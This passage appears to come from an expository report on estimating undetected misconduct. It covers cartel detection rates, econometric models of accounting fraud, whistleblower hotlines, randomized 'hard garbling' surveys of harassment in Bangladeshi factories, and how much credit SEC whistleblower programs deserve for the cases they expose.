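Evidence from other sources on how often cartels collapse could narrow the range. Harrington and Wei mention an estimate that legal manufacturing cartels in Finland had only a 4% chance of ending each year. If illegal cartels collapsed at the same rate, their yearly chance of discovery would be about 14%, and roughly 80% would eventually be caught. But members of an illegal cartel have to meet in secret and can't enforce their agreement in court, so their cartels probably collapse more often, which would make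 the true share discovered lower.

Harrington and Wei also asked whether discovered cartels last as long as others. They do if all cartels face the same risks of discovery and collapse, because the discovered ones are then a representative sample. If some cartels are easier to discover, for instance because they sell to alert industrial buyers, the discovered ones will be unusually short-lived. If some are more likely to collapse, many of those will do so before they are discovered, and the discovered ones will be unusually long-lived.

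To see how large these errors might be, they fitted a model to 224 US cartels that formed between 1960 and 1985. The discovered cartels lasted 5.8 years on average. The average for all cartels was probably between 5.3 and 6.8 years, and the chance of ending was about 17% a year. These estimates suggest that discovered cartels are a reasonable guide to how long cartels last on average. However, the model's limits exclude any sizable group of cartels that almost never collapse or get discovered, and those are the ones an evaluator would most want to know about.

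### A recent estimate for Peru

In *Probability of Cartel Detection*, Galano and García Oré (2026) applied the method to 44 cartels that Peru's competition authority, INDECOPI, punished between 1992 and 2024. The cartels lasted 3.5 years on average, which gives a yearly probability of detection of 25%, with a range of 18–31%. They treat this estimate as an upper bound. Other studies they list found between 10% and 23%, including 10.7% for Spain.

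Peru's higher figure follows directly from the shorter lifetimes, whatever their cause, so it doesn't mean that Peru's authority is better at catching cartels. When Galano and García Oré split the sample by period, they got 61% a year under a law that applied until 2008, while price-fixing was a crime, and 17% under the law that replaced it. The threat of prison might have made cartels collapse sooner in the first period, or the authority might later have become better at uncovering old cartels, in which case the estimate fell because enforcement improved.

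The study also tested the assumption that a cartel's risk of being caught stays the same throughout its life. Older cartels appeared harder to catch, but with only 44 cases the pattern could have arisen by chance (p = 0.076).

The estimate matters in Peru because INDECOPI sets fines by dividing a cartel's illegal profit by the probability of detection. In past cases it used an average probability of 54%, so a profit of $1 million would lead to a fine of about $1.9 million. At 25%, the fine would be $4 million. Galano and García Oré suggest that, at face value, fines have been too low. However, a fine based on profits from the cartel's whole life should use the probability that it is ever detected. A cartel with a 25% probability of detection each year for 3.5 years has a 63% probability overall, which is close to the 54% INDECOPI has used.

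### Separating the decision to cheat from the chance of getting caught

Economists who study accounting fraud usually have more than dates. They know each firm's size, profits, industry and auditor, and they can use these to ask which firms cheat and which cheats get caught. Their starting point is:

P(caught) = P(commit) × P(detect given commit)

An ordinary statistical analysis of caught firms estimates only the rate of detected fraud, so a program that reduces fraud and improves detection at the same time can appear to have no effect.

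The usual solution is a bivariate probit, which the economist Poirier adapted in 1980 for cases where only the product of two outcomes is visible. It gives each firm two hidden scores:

- temptation = xγ + u, and the firm commits fraud if this is above zero
- exposure = zβ + v, and a fraud comes to light if this is above zero

Here x and z are the firm's known characteristics, and γ (gamma) and β (beta) are the weights the analyst wants to estimate. The terms u and v cover everything the analyst can't see. They follow a bell curve and may be correlated, since a reckless manager might be both more tempted and more careless. The probability that a firm gets caught is the probability that both scores are above zero.

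To separate the two scores, the analyst needs at least one characteristic that affects only temptation or only exposure. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. An unexpected event after a fraud has begun, such as a slump that brings in suspicious investors, is a good candidate because it can expose the fraud but the manager couldn't have considered it when deciding whether to cheat. A whistleblower program would be a poor choice because it should affect both temptation and exposure.

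Even with good variables, the data say much more about comparisons between firms than about the total amount of fraud. Imagine that large bonuses tempt managers and press coverage exposes them, and that these shares of firms get caught:

| | Little press coverage | Heavy press coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Small bonuses | 2% | 4% |
| Large bonuses | 4% | 8% |

Large bonuses seem to double the amount of fraud, and heavy coverage seems to double detection, but the table doesn't show how much fraud there is. It fits if 10% of firms with small bonuses and 20% of firms with large ones commit fraud, and 20% of frauds are detected under light coverage and 40% under heavy coverage. It fits equally well if the fraud rates are 20% and 40% and the detection rates are 10% and 20%, which would mean twice as much fraud.

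The bivariate probit distinguishes between such worlds by using the shape of the bell curve, where raising a probability from 10% to 20% takes a smaller change in the score than raising it from 20% to 40%. With enough different levels of bonuses and coverage, one world will fit the data better. The estimated total therefore depends on a curve that researchers chose mostly for convenience. The exception is when frauds in one group are almost certain to come to light, because the detected rate there gives the true level directly. The study of Arthur Andersen's former clients relied on such a group.

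### What these models have changed

In *Corporate Securities Fraud*, Wang (2013) adapted Poirier's model to securities fraud and showed that earlier models could lead to wrong conclusions about antifraud policies. Wang's version assumes that no innocent firm gets caught.

A firm with a strict auditor might restate more often because the auditor finds more of its mistakes, even if the firm makes fewer of them. Researchers who treat restatements as a sign of bad accounting, as many do, can therefore misjudge such a firm. In *The Importance of Separating the Probability of Committing and Detecting Misstatements*, Barton and colleagues used a bivariate probit to re-examine three earlier studies of restatements. They found that separating the two probabilities mattered for interpreting the results, and they recommend that future restatement studies consider doing so.

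In *A Bayesian Partial Identification Approach to Inferring the Prevalence of Accounting Misconduct*, Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014) used simulated data to show that a bivariate probit can also give inaccurate estimates. They generated 2,000 observations with known probabilities of cheating, then tried to recover those probabilities with Wang's model. The estimates were very accurate when the data followed the model's assumptions, but far off when the true relationship followed a wave instead of a straight line. Researchers with real data don't know the true probabilities, so they can't use them to check which case applies.

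### Making the assumptions visible

Hahn and colleagues proposed a more cautious method. They rearranged the basic equation:

P(commit) = P(caught) ÷ P(detect given commit)

The data give P(caught) for each kind of firm but not the denominator, so the researcher has to state a belief about the denominator and then show how the answer changes under other beliefs. This method is called Bayesian partial identification. It is Bayesian because the calculation starts from stated beliefs, called priors, and the identification is partial because even unlimited data of this kind would only narrow the answer to a range.

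The study applied the method to 6,641 profitable US firms from 2004 to 2010. In an average year, the SEC cited about 0.5% of them for accounting misconduct. Without further assumptions, the share that committed misconduct could be anywhere from 0.5% to 100%.

Hahn and colleagues assumed that the average chance of detection was 30%, that detection was about six times as likely with heavy press coverage as with none, and that it was about twice as likely in industries where employees could bring qui tam suits, such as health care and aircraft manufacturing. The last assumption is a reasonable guess about the effect of whistleblowers, but the results depend on it, so citing them as evidence that whistleblowers double detection would be circular.

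Eight versions of the analysis used different limits on how likely any firm could be to cheat and different amounts of uncertainty about detection. In every version, no more than 15% of firms committed misconduct. That limit is far above the 1.7% obtained by dividing the 0.5% of firms caught by the 30% average chance of detection, because an average can hide large differences between firms. Suppose the chance of detection is 58% at half of all firms and 2% at the other half, and that 0.5% of each half gets caught. The average chance is still 30%, but the share committing misconduct is 0.9% in the first half and 25% in the second, or 13% overall.

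The assumptions also affected which firms looked dishonest, although the firms and the SEC's citations were the same each time. In one set of versions, firms with more cash seemed less likely to cheat, and firms with higher profits seemed more likely to. Hahn and colleagues then assumed that cash makes misconduct harder to find and that high profits attract the SEC's attention. Both patterns reversed for ConAgra Foods, the firm they used as an illustration.

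The 15% ceiling is consistent with the estimates from Andersen's former clients, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because both calculations assume that roughly a third of misconduct gets detected. In the Andersen study, that figure came from a comparison between firms, while Hahn and colleagues simply chose it. They acknowledge that studies with similar assumptions about detection will reach similar conclusions.

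### When to report a bound instead of a figure

Researchers can justify a single figure for hidden misconduct when evidence from outside the list of detected cases shows how likely detection is. That evidence can come from a group that faced unusually close scrutiny, or from a random audit by people who don't know what the first search found. Without it, researchers should report a bound, a limit that the true value can't pass if the stated assumptions hold.

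For example, suppose an agency catches 100 frauds and there is good reason to think that σ, the share of frauds detected, is no higher than 0.2. Then people committed at least 500 frauds, and at least 400 went undetected. There is no upper limit unless the researcher can also defend a minimum for σ. If σ is at least 0.05, the total is between 500 and 2,000. Reporting the midpoint of 1,250 would imply more precision than these limits support.

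A bound is often enough to make a decision. Davies and Ormosi estimated that detected cartels do at most one-sixth of all the harm that cartels could do, including the harm that the law deters. They also estimated that undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones. A government deciding whether to look for hidden cartels wouldn't need to know whether the true multiple was two or ten.

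Bounds are much less useful for judging whether a program has improved. Suppose the upper bound on σ was 0.20 before a new whistleblower law and 0.15 after it. Detection might have fallen from 0.20 to 0.10 or risen from 0.05 to 0.15. A researcher can show a change only if the two ranges don't overlap, or if there is good reason to think that error affected both periods equally.

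## Asking employees and testing reporting channels

Employees often know about misconduct that no authority has detected, so another way to measure it is to ask them. The number of reports to internal hotlines already gives many employers a rough measure. But like the number of hospital incident reports, it can rise either because there is more to report or because employees report a larger share of it.

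### Why more reports can be good or bad news

Suppose a company's hotline receives 30 reports a year. Employees might have noticed 40 problems and reported three-quarters of them, or noticed 600 and reported 5%. This uncertainty comes from what employees never reported, so the filters described earlier, which remove cases after someone reports them, don't matter here.

A hotline that receives no reports is just as hard to interpret. When 21st Century Fox faced allegations in 2017 that it had ignored a television host's misconduct, it responded that nobody had ever complained through its anonymous hotline. Soltes (2018) recounts in *The Difficulty of Being Good* that people familiar with the company recalled no discussion of a hotline. The company then said it had had one for more than a decade but had only recently started to "highlight" it to employees. According to NAVEX's *Whistleblowers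 Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, leaders of many firms aim for zero reports, which they can easily achieve by not telling employees the hotline exists.

### Hotline reports and later lawsuits

The best evidence on how to interpret the number of reports comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), which analyzed nearly two million internal reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. It found that firms with more reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less for them.

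*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch's CLS Blue Sky Blog post about an earlier draft, compares firms whose hotline use differed by one standard deviation, a measure of how much firms typically vary. The firms with more active hotlines had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and 6.9% fewer over three years. Their settlements were 8.9% and 20.4% lower over the same periods. Stubben and Welch found no sign that more reports about these firms went to regulators.

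If the number of reports mostly reflected the amount of misconduct, firms with more reports should have faced more lawsuits, but they did not. The study is good evidence against treating a busy hotline as a sign of a bad company. It is much weaker evidence that the reports prevented lawsuits, because firms with active hotlines also tended to be older, more profitable and better governed, and showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings.

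Suppose well-run firms each have 20 problems a year and their employees report half of them, while badly run firms each have 60 and their employees report a tenth. The well-run firms get 10 reports each and the badly run ones get 6, so the firms with more reports have fewer problems, even if nobody acts on the reports. But if problems at a badly run firm doubled to 120 and employees still reported a tenth, its reports would rise from 6 to 12. A manager who sees reports rise at one firm therefore can't use the pattern across firms to tell whether the rise is good news.

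Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of misconduct. Their number would fall if an active hotline helped managers fix problems early, but also if it helped them settle with victims quietly while the misconduct continued.

The data came from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and has drawn stronger conclusions than the evidence supports. In *Hotlines & Headlines* (2019), NAVEX Global told customers that active hotlines can reduce negative news coverage by up to 46%. The figure compares firms that used their hotlines heavily, which had about 7 negative stories each, with firms that used them little, which had about 13. NAVEX also calls the number of reports a firm receives "a measure of its success at creating a speak-up culture." Rewarding managers for that number might just produce more trivial reports.

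### How offenders can silence people who know

Employees may keep quiet because the offender can punish them. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models this as a game between an authority, an official who may be corrupt, and a colleague who knows the truth. The authority investigates with probability q₁ if the colleague complains and q₀ otherwise. The official sees investigations but not complaints, and can threaten to punish the colleague if an investigation happens.

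If the authority investigates only after complaints, q₀ is zero and any investigation proves that the colleague complained. A harsh enough threat will then silence the colleague, and the official never has to carry it out because there is no investigation without a complaint. The authority receives no complaints, even though every official who would gain from corruption is corrupt.

The authority can make such threats harder and riskier to carry out by also investigating some officials whom nobody has complained about. A corrupt official who has threatened to punish a colleague after any investigation must then sometimes punish one who kept quiet, which takes effort and may attract attention.

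The colleague complains if:

q₁(v₁ − x) ≥ q₀(v₀ − x)

Here x is the punishment, v₁ is what an investigation is worth to a colleague who complained, and v₀ is what it is worth to one who kept quiet. If λ (lambda) is the ratio q₁ ÷ q₀, the smallest punishment that silences the colleague is:

x = (λv₁ − v₀) ÷ (λ − 1)

As λ rises, a milder threat is enough and the official has to carry it out less often for each complaint it prevents.

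In one of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's examples, corruption is worth 5 to the official, an investigation costs a corrupt official 10, and each unit of punishment costs the official 20. The colleague's values are v₁ = 4 and v₀ = 1. Their formulas imply that the authority can prevent corruption by investigating half of the officials who face a complaint and about 5.2% of the others. If it instead investigates every official who faces a complaint but still only 5.2% of the others, λ doubles from 9.7 to 19.4, which makes it worthwhile for officials to silence their colleagues. Corruption then returns and the complaints stop.

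A change in British accounting regulation may show the same effect. Until 2004, the Financial Reporting Review Panel investigated company accounts only when someone complained. It then also began investigating a significant number of companies each year without a complaint, which made it harder for a company under investigation to infer that its auditor had reported it. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year in 1999–2004 to 50 a year in 2005–2011. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this only a suggestive anecdote because other explanations are possible.

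### Using changes in complaints to set bounds

Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that, under any single policy, every complaint rate is compatible with any share of corrupt officials, from none to all. A low rate could mean that officials are honest or that their colleagues are afraid to report them, and a high rate could come from corruption or from malicious colleagues who accuse honest officials.

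The authority can learn more if it raises q₁ and q₀ by the same factor, so that λ stays the same. An investigation is then exactly as strong a sign of a complaint as it was before, and threats work just as well. An official who doesn't change their behavior will face the same complaints as before. If the complaint rate changes, some officials must have stopped being corrupt:

fall in the share of corrupt officials ≥ change in the share who face complaints

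Suppose an authority randomly divides government offices into two groups. In the first group, it investigates 20% of officials who face complaints and 4% of the others. In the second, it investigates 50% and 10%, so λ is 5 in both. If 30% of officials face complaints in the first group and 18% in the second, the heavier enforcement stopped at least 12% of officials from being corrupt. So at least 12% are corrupt under the lighter policy, and at most 88% are corrupt under the heavier one. Corruption could have fallen by more than 12 points, because some of the officials who stopped may previously have silenced their colleagues.

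These bounds are wide, but they don't require verifying any complaints. They are valid only if the authority holds λ constant. In another of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's examples, the authority also changes λ, and the share of officials who face complaints falls from 70% to 30% while the share who are corrupt rises from zero to 30%.

The method also has practical problems. Officials and their colleagues need to know the investigation rates, believe them and have time to adjust. The authority has to investigate people whom nobody has accused, which is expensive and may be unpopular. If complaints don't change, the bound on the fall in corruption is zero, which is uninformative. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore suggest lowering λ until people are willing to complain, and only then increasing both investigation rates.

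### Surveys that protect the people who answer

Researchers can provide similar cover in a survey by adding randomness to the answers, so that a "yes" doesn't prove anything about the person who gave it. In one version of a method that Warner introduced in 1965, each respondent secretly rolls a die, says "yes" on a 1 or 2, and answers truthfully on any other number.

The weakness is that frightened people can ignore the die and say "no." *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that many respondents do this. If enough do, a "yes" becomes incriminating again, and researchers can no longer correct for the randomness because they don't know how many people followed the die.

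Hard garbling avoids this by having the survey system, rather than the respondent, change the answers. It records every "yes" as "yes," but also records a known random share of "no" answers as "yes." Let p be the share of people who answer "yes," g the share of "no" answers that the system switches, and y the share of "yes" answers in the records. The recorded "yes" answers include all the real ones and some of the others:

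y = p + (1 − p)g

Solving for p gives:

p = (y − g) ÷ (1 − g)

Suppose a company surveys 1,000 employees and its system switches 20% of the "no" answers to "yes." If the records contain 260 "yes" answers, the recorded share, y, is 0.26, and the true share, p, is (0.26 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8, or 7.5%. About 75 people really said "yes," and the system switched the other 185. A manager who picked one "yes" from the records at random would have a 29% chance of finding someone who had complained.

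Hard garbling makes the estimate less precise because the number of switched answers varies by chance. The 95% margin of error is 3.4 percentage points, whereas with direct questions and the same 7.5% rate it would be 1.6. To reduce the margin to 1.6 with hard garbling, the company would need more than four times as many respondents.

Most of this loss is avoidable. Instead of switching each "no" with a 20% probability, the system can choose exactly 20% of the respondents in advance and record "yes" for all of them, whatever they say. These are the margins of error for the same 1,000 employees:

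| Share switched (g) | Chance that a recorded "yes" is real | Margin if each "no" switches at random | Margin if the system chooses a fixed number in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | ±1.6 points | ±1.6 points |
| 20% | 29% | ±3.4 points | ±1.8 points |
| 50% | 14% | ±6.2 points | ±2.3 points |

Fixing the number within each small team gives workers less protection. If a manager knows that the system chose one person in a team of five, and the team's records contain two "yes" answers, at least one of them must be real.

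### Harassment in Bangladeshi garment factories

Boudreau and colleagues tested hard garbling at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. More than 90% of the managers were men and about 80% of the workers were women. Earlier surveys had suggested that workers there rarely admit to being victims. In a 2017 survey of 1,500 garment workers, 11% said they had witnessed sexual harassment but only 0.1% said they had experienced it (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2024, a later presentation of the study also titled *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*). The gap is probably too large to be explained by several people witnessing the same incident.

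Interviewers from a Bangladeshi university phoned 2,245 workers outside working hours. They asked whether the worker's line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly chose which workers would answer directly and which would answer with hard garbling, with g set at 20%. The results were:

| Type of harassment | "Yes" to a direct question | Increase with hard garbling | Implied rate |
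|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1.5% | 290% | 5.9% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 271% | 6.6% |
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% | 14.4% |

All three rates rose by 4 to 5 percentage points. The percentage increases differ so much because few workers reported physical or sexual harassment when asked directly.

The size of these increases is uncertain. The 2023 paper reports fairly narrow margins of error, but the researchers calculated them with a method they had not planned in advance, though they give a good reason for using it. Boudreau and colleagues use the planned method in the 2024 presentation. Its margins are wider, and each increase could be anywhere from about half a point to nearly nine points. Hard garbling probably made workers more willing to answer "yes," but the 290% figure is less precise than it sounds.

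Confusion could also have produced extra "yes" answers, since the average worker had less than seven years of schooling. Interviewers tested workers' understanding with two questions about how the system worked, and about 9% got at least one wrong. When Boudreau and colleagues counted those workers' answers as "no," the increases were still 3.6 to 3.8 points.

Workers may also have been responding to the interviewer's reassurance that it was "safe to report an issue" rather than to the garbling itself. To test this, interviewers directly asked everyone a fourth sensitive question, about whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. The two groups were equally likely to say "yes," which suggests that the reassurance had not made workers more open in general. The researchers concede that this doesn't settle the matter and propose another trial with the same script but only one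 forced "yes" in every 100 answers. If that worked just as well, the reassurance would probably matter more than the protection garbling provides.

About 72% of teams in the factories had at least one worker who reported threats, 40% had one who reported sexual harassment, and 25% had one who reported physical harassment. But if a team had one worker who reported sexual harassment, there was only an 8% chance that it had another. A company that waited for a second complaint before acting would therefore miss most cases.

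### What workers still don't report

The harassment rates estimated from the garbled answers are probably still too low. The interviewer heard each worker's real answer, and some workers may not have trusted the interviewer or the system. The researchers surveyed only 63% of the workers they tried to recruit, mostly because they couldn't reach the others by phone. Teams where more workers reported threats had slightly lower response rates. Workers who had already quit because of harassment would mostly be missing from the company's lists.

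No independent record exists of what happened, so nobody knows how many victims still said "no." Boudreau and colleagues assume that nobody made a false accusation, which would make their estimates lower bounds. The assumption is reasonable for a one-time survey that covered a stigmatized subject and had no consequences for individual supervisors. It would be less safe if the company used the answers to decide promotions, because garbling also protects people who lie. The researchers looked for signs of false accusations among workers with enough schooling to become supervisors, who might gain from a rival's disgrace, and found no consistent pattern.

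Even a lower bound on harassment helps evaluate the company's own reporting channels. Workers who were asked directly about harassment also said whether they had reported it internally. The researchers calculated from these answers that the company would have learned about threats against 3.7% of workers, physical harassment of 1.0% and sexual harassment of 1.9%. Among workers surveyed with hard garbling, the estimated rates were 13.5%, 5.7% and 7.7%. If the victims who disclosed harassment only because of the garbling had not reported it internally, the company had heard from about 27%, 17% and 24% of victims. The true shares are lower if some victims still said "no" in the survey.

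Hard garbling might work less well for fraud than for harassment, because a survey can only measure misconduct that employees notice. Victims of harassment know what happened to them, but most employees of a company with false accounts don't know that anything is wrong.

### Testing hotlines with trial reports

A company may receive few reports because its hotline is broken. In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested reporting channels by sending four inquiries about possible misconduct to each of nearly 250 US firms. One-fifth of the firms had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong website. About 10% did not respond promptly.

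Soltes describes the method in the 2018 version. The firms were a random sample from 685 large and medium-sized listed companies. The inquiries concerned bribery, financial manipulation, harassment and discrimination. Soltes spread them over two months in random order so firms would be less likely to suspect a test. In the bribery inquiry, a city council member who could influence zoning decisions had asked to use the company's parking lot for his child's school. Soltes sent the inquiries through websites and email because staff who answered the phones wrote down the same story in very different ways. He called the phone lines separately to see whether they worked.

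Some of the obstacles defeated the purpose of an anonymous hotline. One firm accepted anonymous emails only from its employees' work accounts. At another, the employee who answered the phone said it was the wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and offer to take an anonymous report. About 13% of the firms explicitly discouraged anonymous reports, and these firms tended to have more recent regulatory violations.

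A firm with a dead phone line might still have a working website, so the failure rates don't mean that a fifth of firms were impossible to reach. Some of the public contact details may also have been older than the ones employees had. But Soltes could not test 19 firms, some of which listed their hotlines only on internal networks, and smaller companies may well do worse.

A prompt reply also isn't necessarily a good one. In the bribery case, 46 firms gave a definite answer without asking for more information. Slightly more than half said the company could lend the parking lot, and the rest said it could not.

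Trial reports measure whether a message reaches the company and whether somebody answers. They can't show whether real employees know about the hotline or trust it, or whether a company would punish someone who used it. Soltes asked for advice about hypothetical situations, partly to avoid making firms pay for needless investigations, and sent no further information when firms asked. A company might answer such a question politely but suppress an accusation against its chief executive.

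A working hotline is also useless if nobody investigates the reports. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. Before 2014, nobody adequately investigated the ones worth pursuing. The company received at least seven calls over two years about one scheme, which eventually cost it more than $100,000. The manager thought a proper investigation of the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. A trial report would have shown that ADT's hotline accepted calls, but not that the company failed to investigate them adequately.

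Soltes suggests that prosecutors have the FBI test a firm's hotline before giving the firm credit for it. Such tests are cheap and could catch broken lines, but the results would be little help in estimating how much misconduct the firm has.

### Combining surveys with hotline records

An employer can interpret its hotline numbers better if it surveys employees at the same time. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, and a survey with hard garbling finds that 8% of them, or 160 people, saw someone falsify a safety test in the past year. If 16 of those people reported it to the hotline, the reporting rate is 10%. The next year, the survey finds that 6%, or 120 people, saw this happen, and 24 of them reported it. Reports rose by half even though the number of witnesses fell by a quarter, because the reporting rate doubled to 20%.

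This comparison works only if employees are equally honest in both surveys. If a manager frightened people between the surveys, the fall from 8% to 6% might reflect fear instead of fewer falsified tests. The company would also count witnesses rather than incidents, so 40 people who saw the same falsified test would add as much to the total as 40 who each saw a different one.

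## What would have been caught without the whistleblower

Surveys and thorough searches help show how much misconduct stays hidden, but not how much of what whistleblowers report would have come out anyway. Agencies count the cases credited to a program, meaning those that a whistleblower's report helped to make. A credited case is an added case only if nobody would have caught the misconduct without the program, so there can be far fewer added cases than credited ones.

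### Three ways for a fraud to end

Suppose a fraud can end in three ways. Whistleblowers expose frauds at a rate of 0.15 a year, other people expose them at 0.10, and frauds end on their own at 0.10, for instance because the manager behind one retires and nobody ever finds out. The rates compete, since whichever ending comes first rules out the others. The share of frauds that end in a particular way is its rate divided by the sum of the rates, and the average duration is one divided by that sum. For 100 frauds, rounded:

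| | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers expose | 43 | 0 |
| Others expose | 29 | 50 |
| End on their own | 29 | 50 |
| Caught in total | 71 | 50 |
| Average duration | 2.9 years | 5 years |

The program gets credit for 43 cases but adds only 21, because others would eventually have exposed half of the frauds that whistleblowers reported. If o is the rate at which others expose frauds and e is the rate at which frauds end on their own, then:

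added cases ÷ credited cases = e ÷ (o + e)

The whistleblowers' rate doesn't appear in this formula. If it doubled to 0.30, the program would get credit for 60 cases and would have added 30 of them, which is still half. To find out how many of the credited cases the program added, an evaluator has to learn about the other two endings, and the whistleblower cases contain little information about either.

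### Why time saved can matter more than cases added

With constant rates, a fraud that a whistleblower exposes today would otherwise have lasted another five years on average, whether or not someone else would eventually have caught it, so the 43 credited cases prevent about 214 years of fraud. If each year of fraud does $1 million of harm, the program prevents $214 million of harm. Half of that comes from cases that others would have caught anyway, and an evaluator who counted only the added cases would miss it.

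The balance depends on how long frauds last when nobody reports them. Here only e changes:

| Rate of ending on their own (e) | Credited cases per 100 | Added cases per 100 | Average duration without the program | Average duration with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58 | 5 | 9.1 years | 3.8 years |
| 0.10 | 43 | 21 | 5.0 years | 2.9 years |
| 0.50 | 20 | 17 | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |

When frauds almost never stop by themselves, the program catches only five cases in 100 that would otherwise have been missed, but it shortens the average fraud by more than five years. When frauds are brief, most of the cases credited to the program would otherwise have been missed, but it shortens the average fraud by only four months.

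Real frauds don't come to light at constant, independent rates. An insider may decide to talk because investigators are already asking questions, and such a report might speed up detection by a few weeks instead of five years. The example also holds the number of frauds fixed, so it leaves out deterrence.

### What the SEC's own figures say about credit

The SEC used to publish a figure that comes close to separating added cases from credited ones. It divided award winners into those whose information caused staff to open an investigation or examination and those who helped with an existing one. The annual reports that Platt collects show the first group growing from about half of everyone paid since the program began by 2015 to 71% by 2020. The SEC's *OWB 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives a share of 56%, but only for people paid in fiscal 2021. The program had paid 106 people by 2020 and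 214 by 2021, so the cumulative share by 2021 was about 63%.

A report that opens an investigation does not necessarily add a case, because SEC staff might have opened the same investigation a year later. A report can also contribute a great deal to an investigation already under way. The largest award in the program's history, nearly $279 million, went to a whistleblower whose information did not prompt the investigation but "expanded the scope of misconduct charged" (SEC, 2023). Jones Day's *SEC Issues $279 Million Award to a Single Whistleblower* (2023) notes that, according to the redacted order, the information also saved the staff "significant time and resources." Without this whistleblower, there would probably still have been a case, but it might have been narrower and taken longer.

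Under the award rules, the SEC considers whether a whistleblower's information was useful, not whether the agency could have managed without it. When an investigation is already open, the SEC considers whether the information allowed it to bring the action in much less time or with far fewer resources, and whether the information supported more charges or charges against more people. These assessments would be valuable if the agency published them for all its cases.

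Credit is even harder to assign when several people report the same fraud. In one 2021 award, two whistleblowers each gave information that caused the staff to open an investigation. The one who came first, with broader and more current information, received twice as much as the other. If either had kept quiet, the other's information might well have been enough, so perhaps neither whistleblower was essential. The program could still have been essential, since without it both might have stayed silent.

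### Whether cases with whistleblowers end differently

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) is the main study of what whistleblowers contribute to securities cases. It covers SEC and Justice Department actions for financial misrepresentation since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. One of its two sources on whistleblowers is 934 complaints that employees filed between 2002 and 2010 with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the labor agency that handles retaliation claims under the Act. Most of these employees came forward before the SEC could pay awards under Dodd-Frank, and Call and colleagues say they did not set out to evaluate any particular program.

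The finance magazine CFO reported the main results shortly before publication. Of 658 actions, 22.5% involved a whistleblower. Whistleblower involvement went with an 8.5% higher likelihood of a monetary sanction against the firm and a 6.6% higher likelihood of criminal sanctions against employees. Where there were sanctions, the predicted amounts were also much higher:

| | No whistleblower | Whistleblower |
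|---|---|---|
| Penalties on the firm | $8.7 million | $30.7 million |
| Penalties on employees | $22.8 million | $69.4 million |
| Prison sentence | 22.5 months | 41.9 months |

The researchers urged caution about these amounts because a few enormous penalties can dominate an average. Their estimates also changed a lot between drafts. A news release from American University, *Benefits of whistleblower programs outweigh costs* (2014), put the extra penalty per firm at $92.9 million. Four months later, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2015), the researchers' summary of a revised draft, gave $77.0 million. The gap in the table is $22.0 million. The samples and methods differ, so these aren't three measurements of the same thing, but the direction was much more consistent than the size. The estimates of extra prison time varied less, at 27, 22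 and 19 months.

The release's title overstates the study's findings. Larger penalties are mostly transfers, and the study did not total the costs of whistleblower programs.

The results on timing matter more for whether whistleblowers add cases. Regulators began proceedings sooner when a whistleblower was involved, and misconduct came to light faster when the whistleblower had tipped them off. Proceedings lasted longer when the whistleblower joined a case already under way. In the 2015 draft, which covered 1,133 actions since 1978, whistleblower involvement lengthened the whole enforcement action by about ten months, or 10.9%. More evidence takes longer to review, and regulators who have it may hold out for more.

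But comparing how quickly whistleblowers and others expose fraud does not measure the time a program saves. In the earlier example, frauds that whistleblowers expose last 2.9 years on average, and so do the frauds that others expose while the program is running. Others can be first to expose a fraud only if whistleblowers have not already reported it, so the frauds they find are also young. The comparison would therefore show no difference, even though the program had cut the average duration by more than two years. If one group's frauds are exposed faster, the reason may be that whistleblowers report different frauds, such as those with many witnesses.

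### Why stronger cases may attract whistleblowers

An employee is more likely to risk a career to report a huge fraud than a doubtful accounting choice, and huge frauds bring large penalties with or without a whistleblower. Suppose there are 100 large frauds, each with a $50 million penalty, and 100 small ones, each with a $10 million penalty. Half of the large frauds and a tenth of the small ones attract a whistleblower, who makes no difference to the penalty. The average penalty is then about $43 million in the cases with whistleblowers and $24 million in the others. The $19 million difference looks like the whistleblowers' effect, but it arises only because large frauds are more likely to attract them.

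Call and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. One was to adjust for the factors that the SEC and the Justice Department say they consider when setting penalties, such as the harm to innocent people, how widespread the complicity was and whether the firm cooperated. In the 2015 draft, these controls included the fall in the share price when the fraud came out, the number of top executives named and whether the firm had misled its auditor.

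In the 2015 draft, the researchers also reweighted the cases. They estimated how likely each case was to have a whistleblower, given its known features, and gave extra weight to cases that had one even though it was unlikely. In the made-up example, each of the ten small frauds with a whistleblower would count ten times and each of the 50 large ones twice. Both groups would then average $30 million, and the false effect would disappear. With the real cases, reweighting raised the estimated contribution of whistleblowers from 21% to 27.5% of all penalties, so the features the researchers could observe did not account for the gap.

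Neither method can adjust for features that nobody recorded. An employee who has seen an email from the chief executive ordering the fraud is more likely to come forward, but prosecutors who subpoena that email would win a long sentence without the employee's help. The adjustments can also remove part of the real effect. If a whistleblower's evidence leads to charges against three more executives, comparing only cases with equal numbers of charged executives leaves those extra charges out of the whistleblower's measured effect.

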